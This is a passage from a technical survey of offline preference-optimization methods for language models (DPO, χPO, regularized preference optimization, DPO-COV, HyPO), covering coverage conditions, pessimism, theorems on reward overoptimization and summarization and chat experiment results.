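The table sets out what each result assumes. The last column leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the reward class.

| Result | Target | Pessimistic? | Coverage condition | Data needed for a shortfall of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Reward | Yes | Comparison policy, through feature differences | 1/ε² |
| Huang and colleagues, Proposition A.1 | Reward | No | Comparison policy's largest density ratio is 2 | At least exponential in 1/ε |
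| Zhao and colleagues, reverse KL | Reward minus β · reverse KL | Yes | Average D² under the optimal policy | D²_opt/(βε) |
| Ji and colleagues | Reward minus β · reverse KL | Yes | Optimal policy's largest density ratio is at most C | SAC/(βε) for larger β, SAC/ε² for smaller β |
| Zhao and colleagues, forward KL, separate rewards | Reward minus β · forward KL | Yes | Optimal policy's largest density ratio is at most C | SAC²/(βε) |
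| Wu and colleagues | Reward minus β · reverse KL | No | None beyond bounded rewards | e^(1/β)/(βε) |

The choice of target and the choice of β are connected. Adding the KL terms back into J shows that, for any comparison policy π,

shortfall in reward ≤ shortfall in J + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

A fixed β therefore leaves a gap in the reward guarantee that no amount of data can remove. Developers have to reduce β along with the target error to guarantee a smaller shortfall in reward.

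The policy that always gives the safe response has a reverse KL of log 2. To keep its reward shortfall to at most 0.1, with half of that allowed for each term on the right, β has to be about 0.07. The greedy method's factor e^(1/β) is then 2^20, or about a million. Halving both the allowed shortfall and β raises this factor to 2^40, about a trillion, while the pessimistic method's factor 1/(βε) rises only fourfold, from about 280 to about 1,100. When the target is reward, the factor in the greedy guarantee therefore grows exponentially in the inverse of the allowed shortfall, in line with the 1/log n rate in Proposition A.1.

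Pessimism matters less when β is large, because the KL penalty then prevents extreme moves by itself. It can matter a great deal at the β of 0.05 that Song and colleagues used. The threshold from the four-response example, 1/(2 log n), stays above 0.05 until n reaches about 22,000 comparisons, so an unlucky tie could still mislead RLHF below that number. The greedy guarantee becomes useful only at around ten billion comparisons, even ignoring its other constants.

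Pessimism is hard to use because the uncertainty is hard to measure. For a short list of responses, one can count how often each appears, and for linear rewards, one can compute D² from a matrix of features. For a neural network, computing D² exactly would require searching over pairs of reward functions for every response. Zhao and colleagues point to heuristics that approximate D², but their theorem assumes the exact value.

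## Can an offline method be made to work with single-policy coverage?

Pessimistic methods can succeed with single-policy coverage, but they usually need an uncertainty estimate that nobody knows how to compute exactly for a neural network. In their paper on KL-regularization, Huang and colleagues avoid that computation with chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which trains on the same stored pairs as DPO and changes one line of its loss. χPO penalizes a policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy as well as its reverse KL, and the chi-squared divergence measures the uncertainty.

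### Why chi-squared divergence tracks reward error

A policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is ½(C(π) − 1), where C(π) is the L₁ coverage coefficient, the density ratio between the two policies averaged over the policy's own responses. A reward model's squared average error under π is at most C(π) times its mean squared error on reference responses. The error reaches this limit when its size is proportional to the density ratio. Preference data determine only differences in reward, so the proof applies the same bound to the error in the reward difference between a response from π and one from the reference policy.

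Reverse KL grows much more slowly, because a response with probability q under the policy and p under the reference adds q²/p to C(π) but only q log(q/p) to the KL. In the running example, RLHF at β = 0.1 moved 97.8% of the probability to the missing third response when a flawed reward model rated the three responses 0, −1 and 1. The KL penalty for this move is about 0.67, which is less than the gain in learned reward. The chi-squared penalty at the same β would be about 48.

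### From the penalty to the loss

Like DPO, χPO reads the reward off the policy. Suppose the penalty has the form β · E_ref[f(z)], where z is the density ratio π/π_ref. If the best policy gives every response some probability, its derivative condition is

r(x, y) = β f′(z) + a constant for the prompt.

For KL, f(z) = z log z and the derivative is log z + 1, which leads to DPO. For chi-squared divergence, f(z) = ½(z − 1)² and the derivative is z − 1. With both penalties the derivative is z + log z, because the constants cancel. The loss for a pair is therefore

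−log σ( clip[ βφ(z⁺) − βφ(z⁻) ] ), where φ(z) = z + log z.

The KL term keeps every response's probability positive, because the slope of log z is infinite at zero. Under a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give a response a probability of exactly zero, and the derivative condition then fails. In the running example with β = 0.1, the best policy would always give the first response, and it would do the same if the second response had a reward of −5 instead of 0, so nobody could recover the reward from the policy. Any positive weight on the KL term is enough to prevent this, and changing the weight changes the guarantee by only a small constant factor.

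Clipping keeps the predicted reward difference between −2R and 2R. True rewards lie between 0 and R, so true differences are at most R in magnitude and clipping never changes a correct prediction. A prediction that reaches the limit must be wrong by at least R, and the proof uses this to bound how often predictions reach the limit on reference pairs.

The new link also limits how far the best policy can move from the reference. Density ratios average to 1 over reference responses, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less. Any other response has a reward at most R higher, so its φ(z) and z are both at most 1 + R/β. Under KL, the cap on z is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the mixed penalty lowers the cap from about 485 million to 21.

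With the flawed reward model above, the mixed penalty at β = 0.1 reduces the probability of the third response from 97.8% to about 1%, and the best response still has a probability of about 99%. Huang and colleagues also note that DPO and χPO differ in which probabilities they lower. In the four-response example, DPO with a small β lowers the probability of every response in the data, while χPO raises the probability of the safe response.

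### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee concerns true expected reward, without a penalty. To shorten it, let

E = V² e^(4R) log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of comparisons, |Π| the number of candidate policies, δ the allowed chance of failure and V a bound on differences in implicit reward. Theorem 3.1 then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, χPO's shortfall from any comparison policy with coverage coefficient C is at most of order

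√(C · E) + βC + E/β.

The first term is the reward error that carries over to the comparison policy. The second is bias, because the penalty makes a good policy look worse than it is. The third accounts for overoptimization and grows as β shrinks. The bound depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy, and it holds for all comparison policies at once. The reference policy has C = 1, so the bound also limits how much worse χPO can become than its starting point.

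Setting β = √(E/C) makes all three terms equal to √(C · E). About C · log(|Π|/δ)/ε² comparisons are then enough for a shortfall of ε, ignoring the factors in V and R. But this β depends on C, which developers don't know for the policy they hope to match. If they set β = √E instead, the bound becomes C√E, which is three times √(C · E) when C = 9. Huang and colleagues prove that, when the policies are generated by a set of bounded reward models, some β achieves the better rate for every comparison policy simultaneously, but they don't know how to find that β from data.

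The constants are too large for the theorem to predict how much data a real training run needs. With R = 1, V = 2 and C = 2, the bound requires about 200 million × log(|Π|/δ) comparisons to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. The factor e^(4R) comes from the flatness of the logistic curve, as in the earlier bounds for RLHF.

### How the proof cancels poor coverage

Let r̂ be the trained policy's implicit reward, βφ(π̂/π_ref). Training fits r̂ to the comparisons, so it predicts reward differences between reference responses accurately, with a mean squared error of ε². The policy π̂ also maximizes expected r̂ minus the mixed penalty, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward.

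It follows that the shortfall is at most the sum of two parts. One is the amount by which r̂ minus the penalty underrates the comparison policy. By the error bound, this is at most about √(C · ε²) + βC. The other is the amount by which r̂ minus the penalty overrates the trained policy. If Ĉ is the trained policy's coverage coefficient, this is at most about

√(Ĉ · ε²) − ½βĈ.

The subtracted term grows in proportion to Ĉ, while the error grows only in proportion to its square root, so the expression never exceeds ε²/(2β), however large Ĉ is. With a KL penalty, the subtracted term can grow as slowly as the logarithm of Ĉ, so it cannot offset the error in general.

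Bounding implicit rewards by V also bounds every candidate policy's density ratio by about V/β, so one might object that global coverage holds by assumption. Huang and colleagues reply that this bound alone would give a weaker theorem. If V/β is substituted for the trained policy's coverage and the best β is chosen, the shortfall shrinks like n^(−1/3), whereas with the cancellation it shrinks like n^(−1/2).

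### The assumption on implicit rewards

The theorem assumes that the set of candidate policies contains the best policy under the mixed penalty (realizability), and that each candidate's implicit rewards for any two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V.

The bound V matters most for responses missing from the data, because the new link alone still lets different policies fit the data equally well, as in DPO. If the third response is again missing and β = 1, multiplying the first two probabilities by a common factor now changes the loss, but multiplying them by slightly different factors can leave it unchanged. For example, the policy (0.071, 0.029, 0.9) implies the true 73.1% chance that the first response beats the second, so it fits the data as well as the optimal policy does. Clipping cannot exclude this policy either, because clipping affects only pairs in the data.

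The assumption excludes the drifted policy. Under the new link, that policy's implicit reward for the third response is about 909 higher than for the first, whereas under DPO's logarithmic link the gap is only about 8.7. The new link therefore makes a given bound much more restrictive. With V = 2 and β = 1, no candidate policy can give the third response more than 0.3% of the time.

Huang and colleagues say in the main text that developers can measure V and control it by clipping. They are more cautious in the appendix about enforcing the bound, because removing every policy that breaks it would require checking all pairs of responses. Bounding each response's implicit reward separately could exclude the best policy, since the constant for the prompt is unknown.

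They also analyze a version that avoids V by using a separate reward model. It fits a bounded reward model to the pairs, then uses an algorithm such as PPO to maximize the learned reward minus a chi-squared penalty. The penalty replaces the density ratio with π/(π_ref + ηπ), which cannot exceed 1/η. Without this smoothing, a few very large ratios could dominate a penalty estimated from a sample of prompts. The resulting bound has the same three terms, plus an error from imperfect optimization and another from using a finite number of prompts, which more unlabeled prompts reduce without new human judgments.

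### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries with human preferences. The reference policy was a fine-tuned Pythia-1b, a language model with about one billion parameters, and the training set had 92,900 comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each trained model's summaries against those in the fine-tuning data on 512 prompts. The table gives the win rate at the end of training, with the standard error over three random seeds.

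| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform within error of each other in the usual setting for DPO (β = 0.05 and one pass). With longer training or a smaller β, DPO collapses while χPO mostly maintains its performance. During the two-pass run, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, while χPO kept improving before leveling off. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference policy in reverse KL. The experiment supports the claim that χPO is more robust to overoptimization, but a developer who tuned DPO well would have gained little in final quality by switching.

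The comparison also gives χPO two advantages. At the same β, χPO is more strongly regularized than DPO because it adds a second penalty to DPO's KL penalty, and the table has no DPO runs with a larger β. Huang and colleagues also searched over two settings for χPO that DPO doesn't have. They describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in the table differ by a factor of ten.

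Because of those extra settings, most of the runs did not use the theorem's link function. Density ratios for whole responses can be very large, which made training unstable, so the experiments used z^α + γ log z with α either ¼ or 1. The published settings list α as 1.25 or 2.00, which apparently means 1 + α. If so, only the run with β = 0.05 and two passes used the full chi-squared penalty. With α = ¼, R = 1 and β = 0.05, the cap on density ratios rises from 21 to about 194,000, still far below the cap for KL. Huang and colleagues state that this weaker penalty also has a single-policy guarantee, but with a slower rate.

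### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, keep DPO's logarithmic link and add a term that rewards the policy for imitating good responses. They call the method regularized preference optimization. Its loss is

DPO loss + ηβ × average of −log π(y|x) over baseline responses,

where η is a positive weight. The baseline responses can come from any distribution that the data cover, and in their experiments they are the preferred responses from the dataset. If they come from the reference policy instead, the added term is the forward KL plus a constant.

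The supervised loss breaks DPO's tie between policies that put different amounts of probability on responses missing from the data. Moving probability s to the missing third response leaves the DPO loss unchanged but raises the supervised loss by −log(1 − s), so any positive weight on the supervised loss makes s = 0 optimal. Liu and colleagues point out that β only scales each pair's gradient, while the supervised loss changes the gradient's direction.

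They derive the loss from a pessimistic problem:

max over π, min over r of { η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r) }.

L(r) is the usual reward loss on the comparisons, and E_base averages over baseline responses. For each policy, the minimum selects a reward function that fits the comparisons well but gives the policy a low score relative to the baseline. A policy does well only if it scores highly under every plausible reward function. Unlike the method of Zhan and colleagues, this one doesn't need an explicit list of plausible reward functions, because L(r) penalizes the implausible ones.

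The solution to this max-min problem has a single-policy guarantee. If β = 1/√N and η is also of order 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, the shortfall in expected reward is of order

( (C_pair² + 1) · √(log of the size of the reward class) + KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) / √N,

apart from a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward. The coefficient C_pair is the largest possible ratio of two errors: a reward function's average error when it compares π with the baseline, and its root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data. It can be small even when density ratios are large, provided that the reward functions share features. χPO's guarantee does not take advantage of shared features in this way. With these choices, the weight ηβ on the supervised loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

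Nobody can easily solve the max-min problem for a language model, so Liu and colleagues exchange the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward r, the best policy π_r is then the usual closed form, and the maximum value of E_π[r] − β · KL is the average of β log Z(x). The terms multiplied by η become

β log Z − E_base[r] = −β · E_base[ log(π_r/π_ref) ],

because r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z. This is the supervised loss, up to a constant. Writing L(r) in terms of π_r gives the DPO loss, and the reward has disappeared from the problem.

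### The exchange needs convexity

Exchanging a maximum and a minimum can change the answer, but Liu and colleagues prove that it does not here if the set of reward functions is compact and "convex-like". Convex-like means that for any two reward functions in the set and any weights, the set contains a reward function whose objective, for every policy, is no higher than the weighted average of the two functions' objectives. Any set that contains every weighted average of its members is convex-like, such as the set of rewards linear in fixed features. Huang and colleagues argue that the condition does not hold in practice for language models, and their Proposition A.1 shows that the guarantee can fail without it.

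In the four-response example, the two reward models with equal DPO loss also have equal supervised loss, so adding the supervised term does not distinguish them. The max-min version would still succeed, because a policy that favors either rare response scores badly under one of the two models.

Adding the weighted averages of the two models makes the method work. The equal-weight average assigns both rare responses a rating of 0.5, the same as the safe response, and fits the data just as well. It also has the lowest value of the combined objective. With n = 10 and β = 0.1, the resulting policy gives the safe response 83% of the time and has a regret of about 0.002, compared with 0.47 for the wrong model alone.

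The proposition rules out a general guarantee, but its counterexample uses a set of only two reward functions. A large network can represent vastly more, perhaps including many close to such averages. Experiments would have to show whether real networks come close enough to convexity for the supervised loss to act pessimistically.

Huang and colleagues group two other methods with this one. They say Cen and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for linear models, where the convexity condition holds. To allow for errors in the reward model's scores, Fisch and colleagues maximize the policy's worst-case improvement over a family of plausible reward models, which they show amounts to adding a KL term to their distillation loss. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as earlier ones on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

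### Corrupted labels and long responses

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the same idea to data with wrong labels and a bias toward long answers. Its offline method, DPO-COV, keeps the supervised loss as its source of pessimism and adds a correction for each problem.

To handle corrupted labels, the method adds a separate noise term for each comparison to the reward difference inside the logistic function. A penalty λ on the total size of the estimated noise favors explanations in which few labels are wrong. The best noise estimate has a closed form, so training doesn't need to search for it. The noise terms limit how much any one pair can influence the policy. In ordinary DPO, when the policy strongly disagrees with a pair's label, that pair has a gradient weight close to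 1, leaving out the factor β. With λ = 0.2, the weight cannot exceed 0.2, so a few mislabeled pairs do less damage.

To penalize length, they subtract ω times the number of tokens from the reward when training the policy, but not when fitting the reward. The implicit reward becomes β log(π/π_ref) plus ω times the length. If people prefer an answer that is 100 tokens longer and ω = 0.01, length alone accounts for a reward difference of 1 in the loss, so training shifts less probability toward the longer answer.

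Chen and colleagues prove error bounds for reward minus the length penalty. They report that their rates match the best known ones for clean data without a length penalty, even with corrupted labels. With λ at least 1 and ω = 0, DPO-COV is DPO plus the supervised loss, so the four-response example also applies to it. Any single-policy guarantee for DPO-COV therefore needs assumptions that exclude that example.

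### When no reward function explains the preferences

All these guarantees assume the Bradley–Terry model, which cannot represent cyclic preferences. Without a reward function, "the best policy" needs another definition. Huang and colleagues use the minimax winner, the policy whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. They prove that single-policy coverage is then not enough for any algorithm. Their Theorem 7.1 gives two problems with the same reference policy and the same two candidate preference models. In each problem, some minimax winner has a density ratio of at most 2. Yet every algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of the problems, however many comparisons it receives.

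For example, suppose the data contain only responses A and B, equally often, and each beats the other half the time. In one world, A beats an unseen response C 75% of the time and C always beats B, so the minimax winner always gives A. In another, B beats C 75% of the time and C always beats A, so the minimax winner always gives B. Each winner has a density ratio of 2 relative to the data, so single-policy coverage holds in both worlds. But the data look the same in both, so an offline method can't tell which policy to choose. The policy with the best worst case across the two worlds gives each response a third of the time, and in either world some opponent beats it 58% of the time.

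This could not happen under Bradley–Terry, because if A and B win equally often against each other, they have the same reward and must do equally well against C. Without a reward function, we cannot infer from comparisons among covered responses how those responses would do against uncovered ones.

Huang and colleagues replace single-policy coverage with a local condition. For any policy, the data must cover some opponent that does nearly as well against it as the best opponent would. The example violates this condition because the best opponent for B in the first world is C. For problems that satisfy the condition, they propose an iterative version of χPO. It first uses least squares to fit a model of pairwise preferences. It then repeatedly scores responses by their predicted margin over the current policy and updates the policy with the link z + log z. The output is an equal mixture of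 all the policies along the way.

For any chosen level C of chi-squared divergence, the error of this method is at most of order

(advantage of the best opponent over the best one within C) + C · (1/√n + V/√m),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of labeled comparisons and m the number of unlabeled pairs from the reference policy. The bound holds for the most favorable C. It requires more than coverage of the minimax winner, but the data don't have to cover every policy. They can miss an opponent entirely if a covered one would do almost as well.

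## How does hybrid preference optimization add online samples to DPO?

χPO and the supervised loss both work on stored responses alone. Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which Song and colleagues propose as a remedy for the failure they prove, also uses unlabeled online samples. They serve only to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, so that training can penalize the movement.

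### From a KL limit to a penalty

RLHF needs less coverage than DPO because a bounded reward model keeps its policy within a reverse KL of 2R′/β. DPO has no such limit, so Song and colleagues add one. In the ideal version, developers go through every candidate policy, discard those outside the limit, and choose the best-fitting policy from the rest:

maximize L(π) subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β,

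where L(π) is the DPO loss with its sign reversed, the average log-likelihood of the recorded choices.

Nobody can search all the settings of a neural network this way, so HyPO replaces the limit with a penalty:

maximize L(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of KL. In theory the limit determines its value, but developers don't know R′ exactly, so they tune λ by hand.

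The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective always fits the data best among policies with no more KL than it has. Song and colleagues call the penalized and KL-constrained problems equivalent, but the converse can fail. If a best-fitting policy already lies inside the KL limit, the multiplier is zero and the penalized problem becomes DPO.

This happens in the running example when the third response is missing from the data. With R′ = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 2. A policy that keeps the other two responses in their reference proportions can then give the third up to about 38.6% of the time. A policy that fits the preferences perfectly can still give it about 37.5% of the time within the limit. That policy has the best possible DPO loss, but its J is −1.54, compared with 0.5 for the reference policy.

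The penalty does better here than the limit it replaces. All the tied policies have the same likelihood, so even a tiny λ selects the one with the lowest KL. That policy gives the third response about 0.1% of the time, and its J is almost 0.620, the optimum.

The size of λ matters more when the data are misleading. Suppose the first response wins 73.1% of 499 comparisons with the second, and the third response happens to beat the second in their only comparison. DPO then has no best policy, because its loss keeps falling as the third response's probability rises toward 1. The table gives the policy that maximizes the penalized objective for different values of λ, with β = 1.

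| λ | Probability of first response | Probability of third response | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | approaches 0 | approaches 100% | approaches −6.9 |
| 0.0001 | 69.3% | 5.2% | 0.43 |
| 0.001 | 71.7% | 1.9% | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 72.4% | 0.7% | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 71.1% | 0.3% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.59 |

A λ of 0.0001 prevents the collapse, but the policy is still worse than the reference. A λ of 1 keeps the policy so close to the reference that it learns too little from the 499 informative comparisons.

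The supervised loss of Liu and colleagues also breaks the tie, and it needs no sampling. But Song and colleagues point out that this loss and similar ones amount to a forward KL, whereas HyPO penalizes reverse KL. Moving 10% of the reference policy's probability onto one rare response raises forward KL by about 0.10, whether the reference gives that response once in a thousand times or once in a million. It raises reverse KL by 0.37 in the first case and 1.06 in the second. HyPO's penalty therefore discourages moves to very rare responses more strongly, though only in proportion to the logarithm of their rarity.

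### Why β does not do this job

DPO already has a parameter, β, that controls KL in the objective J. In the DPO loss, however, β sets how large a change in probability corresponds to a given difference in reward. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to fit the same preferences.

No value of β limits the total probability of the stored responses. In the running example, the best-fitting policy multiplies the odds of the first response against the second by e when β = 1 and by e^20 when β = 0.05. For either β, the loss does not depend on how much probability the policy gives to a third response that is missing from the dataset.

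When the preference data miss a response, DPO does not enforce the KL constraint even at the optimal solution, because a policy that has drifted from the reference policy also minimizes the loss. Raheja and Pochhi write that DPO enforces the constraint at the optimal solution but not during training, which overstates DPO's enforcement in this case.

λ and β are on different scales. In J, β sets the weight of the KL term relative to reward, while λ sets its weight relative to the log-likelihood of human choices. A λ of 0.0001 and a β of 0.05 therefore don't mean that HyPO's penalty is 500 times weaker than RLHF's.

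### One training step

Each step of HyPO combines an ordinary DPO update with an update that reduces KL:

1. Draw a batch of stored preference pairs and compute the gradient of the DPO log-likelihood.
2. Draw prompts from the same dataset and generate two responses to each from the current policy.
3. Compute the log-probability of each new response under the policy and the reference policy, and use the difference to estimate the gradient of the reverse KL.
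4. Change the parameters in the direction of the DPO gradient minus λ times the KL gradient.

The third step needs some care, because the distribution that generates the samples also changes with the parameters. For one prompt, the reverse KL is the sum over all responses of π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Differentiating the product gives two sums:

∇KL = Σ ∇π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y).

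The second sum equals Σ ∇π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Writing ∇π(y) as π(y) · ∇log π(y) turns the first into an average over the policy's own responses:

∇KL = E_π[ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) · ∇log π(y) ].

A response's log-ratio acts as its weight. If the policy gives a response far more often than the reference does, the weight is large and positive, so reducing the KL lowers that response's probability.

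Training software differentiates whatever expression a programmer writes, so the expression's gradient has to match this formula. Averaging the log-ratio over the samples and differentiating it gives E_π[∇log π(y)], which is zero, so the penalty would have no effect on average. HyPO instead multiplies log π(y) by the log-ratio and applies a stop-gradient to the log-ratio, which makes the software treat it as a fixed number. Without the stop-gradient, the software would differentiate both factors, adding the gradient of the policy's negative entropy. Training would then also push the policy toward more random responses.

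The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Song and colleagues reduce the noise with a leave-one-out baseline: from each response's log-ratio they subtract the log-ratio of the other response to the same prompt. If the responses are a and b, with log-ratios ℓ_a and ℓ_b, the estimate becomes

½ (ℓ_a − ℓ_b) · (∇log π(a) − ∇log π(b)).

The subtraction adds no bias because the two draws are independent and ∇log π averages to zero. The result resembles a DPO update with the response that has drifted further as the rejected one.

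For example, suppose training has reached the drifted policy, which gives the third response 90% of the time, and the two samples are the third response and the first. Their log-ratios are 6.8 and −1.9, so the update lowers the third response's probability and raises the first's, with a weight of 8.7. But 81% of the time both samples are the third response and the estimate is zero, so the penalty works best before the policy has concentrated on a single response.

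Online samples also miss rare responses, but these gaps do less harm than gaps in offline data. A response that the policy almost never gives cannot lower J much, however inaccurate its implicit reward. If the response becomes more likely, it appears in the samples more often. With only two draws per prompt, training reacts quickly only if similar drift occurs across many prompts.

HyPO has no reward model to score new responses, so its KL update penalizes a good new response as much as a bad one with the same log-ratio. Raheja and Pochhi attribute the advantage of online methods to exploring high-reward responses that are missing from the data. HyPO's samples can't provide this advantage because the algorithm has no way to identify which ones have a high reward.

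### What does the guarantee cover?

Theorem D.1 in the preprint (F.1 in the conference version) gives HyPO the same type of bound as RLHF. If a policy's reverse KL is at most 2R′/β and its implicit reward predicts reward differences between reference responses with a mean squared error of at most ε, the policy's shortfall from the optimum is O(C√ε), where C is the KL-ball coefficient.

The proof follows the one for RLHF but uses the KL limit in place of the bounded reward model. The limit also rules out the counterexample for DPO, because the policy in that counterexample has infinite reverse KL.

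The theorem applies to the hard limit, but HyPO uses a penalty, and tuning λ does not guarantee that the final policy meets the limit. Meeting it may not help much, as the policy with a J of −1.54 shows. That policy is consistent with the theorem because the bound multiplies an error of about 7 in the third response's relative reward by a coefficient of 386, which makes the bound far larger than the actual shortfall of 2.16.

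The theorem also assumes a small error ε without showing how many comparisons would achieve it. RLHF's bounded rewards link ε to the number of comparisons, but a KL limit doesn't bound implicit rewards. The policy that always gives the first response has a reverse KL of only log 2, about 0.69, but its implicit reward for the second response is minus infinity.

### The summarization experiments

Song and colleagues tested HyPO in 2024 on the TL;DR summarization data with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on human-written summaries, then trained it with DPO or HyPO for one pass over the comparisons. Both methods used β = 0.05, and HyPO used λ = 0.0001. GPT-4 judged the summaries of 600 validation posts. The table gives means over three random seeds, with standard deviations in parentheses.

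| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | Reward-model score | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 (2.5) | 0.16 (0.05) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 (2.4) | 0.37 (0.05) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 (0.4) | 2.43 (0.10) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 (1.9) | 2.51 (0.13) | 49.0 (4.2) |

The clearest result is the fall in KL, which HyPO reduces by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, many times what variation between seeds could explain. The gain in win rate is convincing for the larger model, but the smaller model's gain of 4.3 points is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with three seeds. The reward-model scores for the larger model are too close to distinguish the methods.

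A KL penalty should reduce KL, so the accompanying rise in quality is more informative, since a policy that stays closer to its starting point could easily have learned less. But the published comparison includes only one value of β for DPO. A larger β or earlier stopping might also have reduced DPO's KL, and without those runs we can't tell how much of the gain required online samples.

The coverage theorem explains little of the gain. In the 2.8B experiment, the reward model gave HyPO's summaries an average score of 2.51, so R′ must be at least 2.51 and the limit 2R′/β at least 100. DPO's policy had a KL of 69, which was already within that limit. (Centering the scores could reduce R′, but R′ would have to fall below about 1.7 for the limit to exclude DPO's policy.) Theorem D.1 therefore covers both policies and does not predict a difference between them.

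Neither the DPO policy nor the HyPO policy was well covered in the sense of the theorems. A policy's L₁ coverage coefficient is at least e raised to its reverse KL, because the average of a ratio is at least the exponential of its average logarithm. The coefficient is therefore above 500 billion for the 1.4B model trained with HyPO and above 10^19 for DPO. HyPO is a large improvement, but C√ε is still too large to be useful for either policy.

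In another experiment, Song and colleagues trained the 2.8B model for five passes over the data and measured the reverse KL on 300 validation examples. HyPO's KL stayed below DPO's. They conclude that HyPO mitigates overfitting, but they plot only the KL for these runs, not win rates, so how much quality HyPO keeps after five passes is unknown. The lower KL probably helps, since Huang and colleagues found that DPO's win rate collapses over four passes on the same dataset.

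### The chat experiments

For general chat, Song and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. To save computation, they trained only the last four layers. They evaluated the models mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often an automated judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, and MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

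| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0 | 25.3 | 8.10 |
| After DPO | 28.4 | 30.9 | 7.75 |
| After HyPO | 30.7 | 32.2 | 8.09 |

HyPO beats DPO on all three measures. On MT-Bench, though, HyPO only matches the original model, while DPO scores below it. On five other benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the average was 65.1 before training, 65.3 after DPO and 65.5 after HyPO. These differences are too small to matter, and DPO scored higher than HyPO on two of the five. The chat results have no error bars.

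The larger problem is that HyPO's chat runs included a length penalty, and the published settings for DPO list none. The penalty adds 0.02 per token to the log-ratio of each new response. An answer 100 tokens longer than the other in its pair therefore has an extra 2 added to its log-ratio, which training treats as more drift and counters by lowering the answer's probability. The first column of the table adjusts for length in the evaluation, but this doesn't undo the penalty's effect on training. The gains could come from the KL term, the length penalty or both, and separating them would require running HyPO without the length penalty. The summarization runs don't have this confound, so they are better evidence.

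### What does the sampling cost?

HyPO needs neither a reward model nor the value network that PPO uses to predict future reward, so its memory requirements stay close to DPO's. Song and colleagues say in their abstract that HyPO also preserves DPO's computational efficiency, but their training times don't support this.

| Task | Hardware | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 4 GPUs with 48 GB each | 1–2 hours | 4–5 hours |
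| Chat | 8 Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 GB each | 3 hours | 18 hours |

The extra time goes into generating text, because a language model generates one token at a time but can score a stored response in a single pass. The summaries had at most 53 tokens. Chat answers are usually much longer, which helps explain why the time grew sixfold for chat.

HyPO also has a lower win rate than PPO on summarization. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, but they use PPO figures from an earlier paper instead of running PPO themselves, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They say the gap may mean that their theory does not explain every benefit of online RLHF, and suggest that a separate reward model might generalize better to new responses. HyPO's results are compatible with that explanation, since it controls drift but has no reward model to score the responses it samples.

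All of this evidence comes from one paper and from models that were small even by 2024 standards. Independent replications are hard to find. Raheja and Pochhi's 2026 survey presents HyPO as a hybrid remedy for poor coverage and restates its loss function, but its only source for the method is the original paper.

### Other methods with the same name

At least two other methods have nearly the same name, and their results are not evidence about this one.

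Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, introduce Hybrid-DPO, which they also abbreviate HyPO. Their method is entirely offline and addresses pairs where the reference policy assigns the rejected response a higher probability. DPO measures progress relative to the reference, so its gradient on such a pair shrinks once the policy has improved on the reference, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

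Suppose β = 1, the preferred response's log-probability is 3 lower than the rejected one's under the reference policy, and training has narrowed the gap to 1. DPO gives this pair a gradient weight of only 0.12. For such pairs, Yuan and colleagues set the reference policy's gap to zero, treating it as neutral, which raises the weight to 0.73. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on instruction-following benchmarks.

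This change doesn't help with missing responses, because the new loss still depends on the policy only through the ratio between two stored responses.

The other method called HPO comes from *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024). It combines offline pairs with online samples, which are new responses that people compare during training. Bose and colleagues note that the two methods share a name, and they describe the version by Song and co-authors as essentially offline DPO with unlabeled online data as a regularizer.

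## What changes when online samples receive new preference labels?

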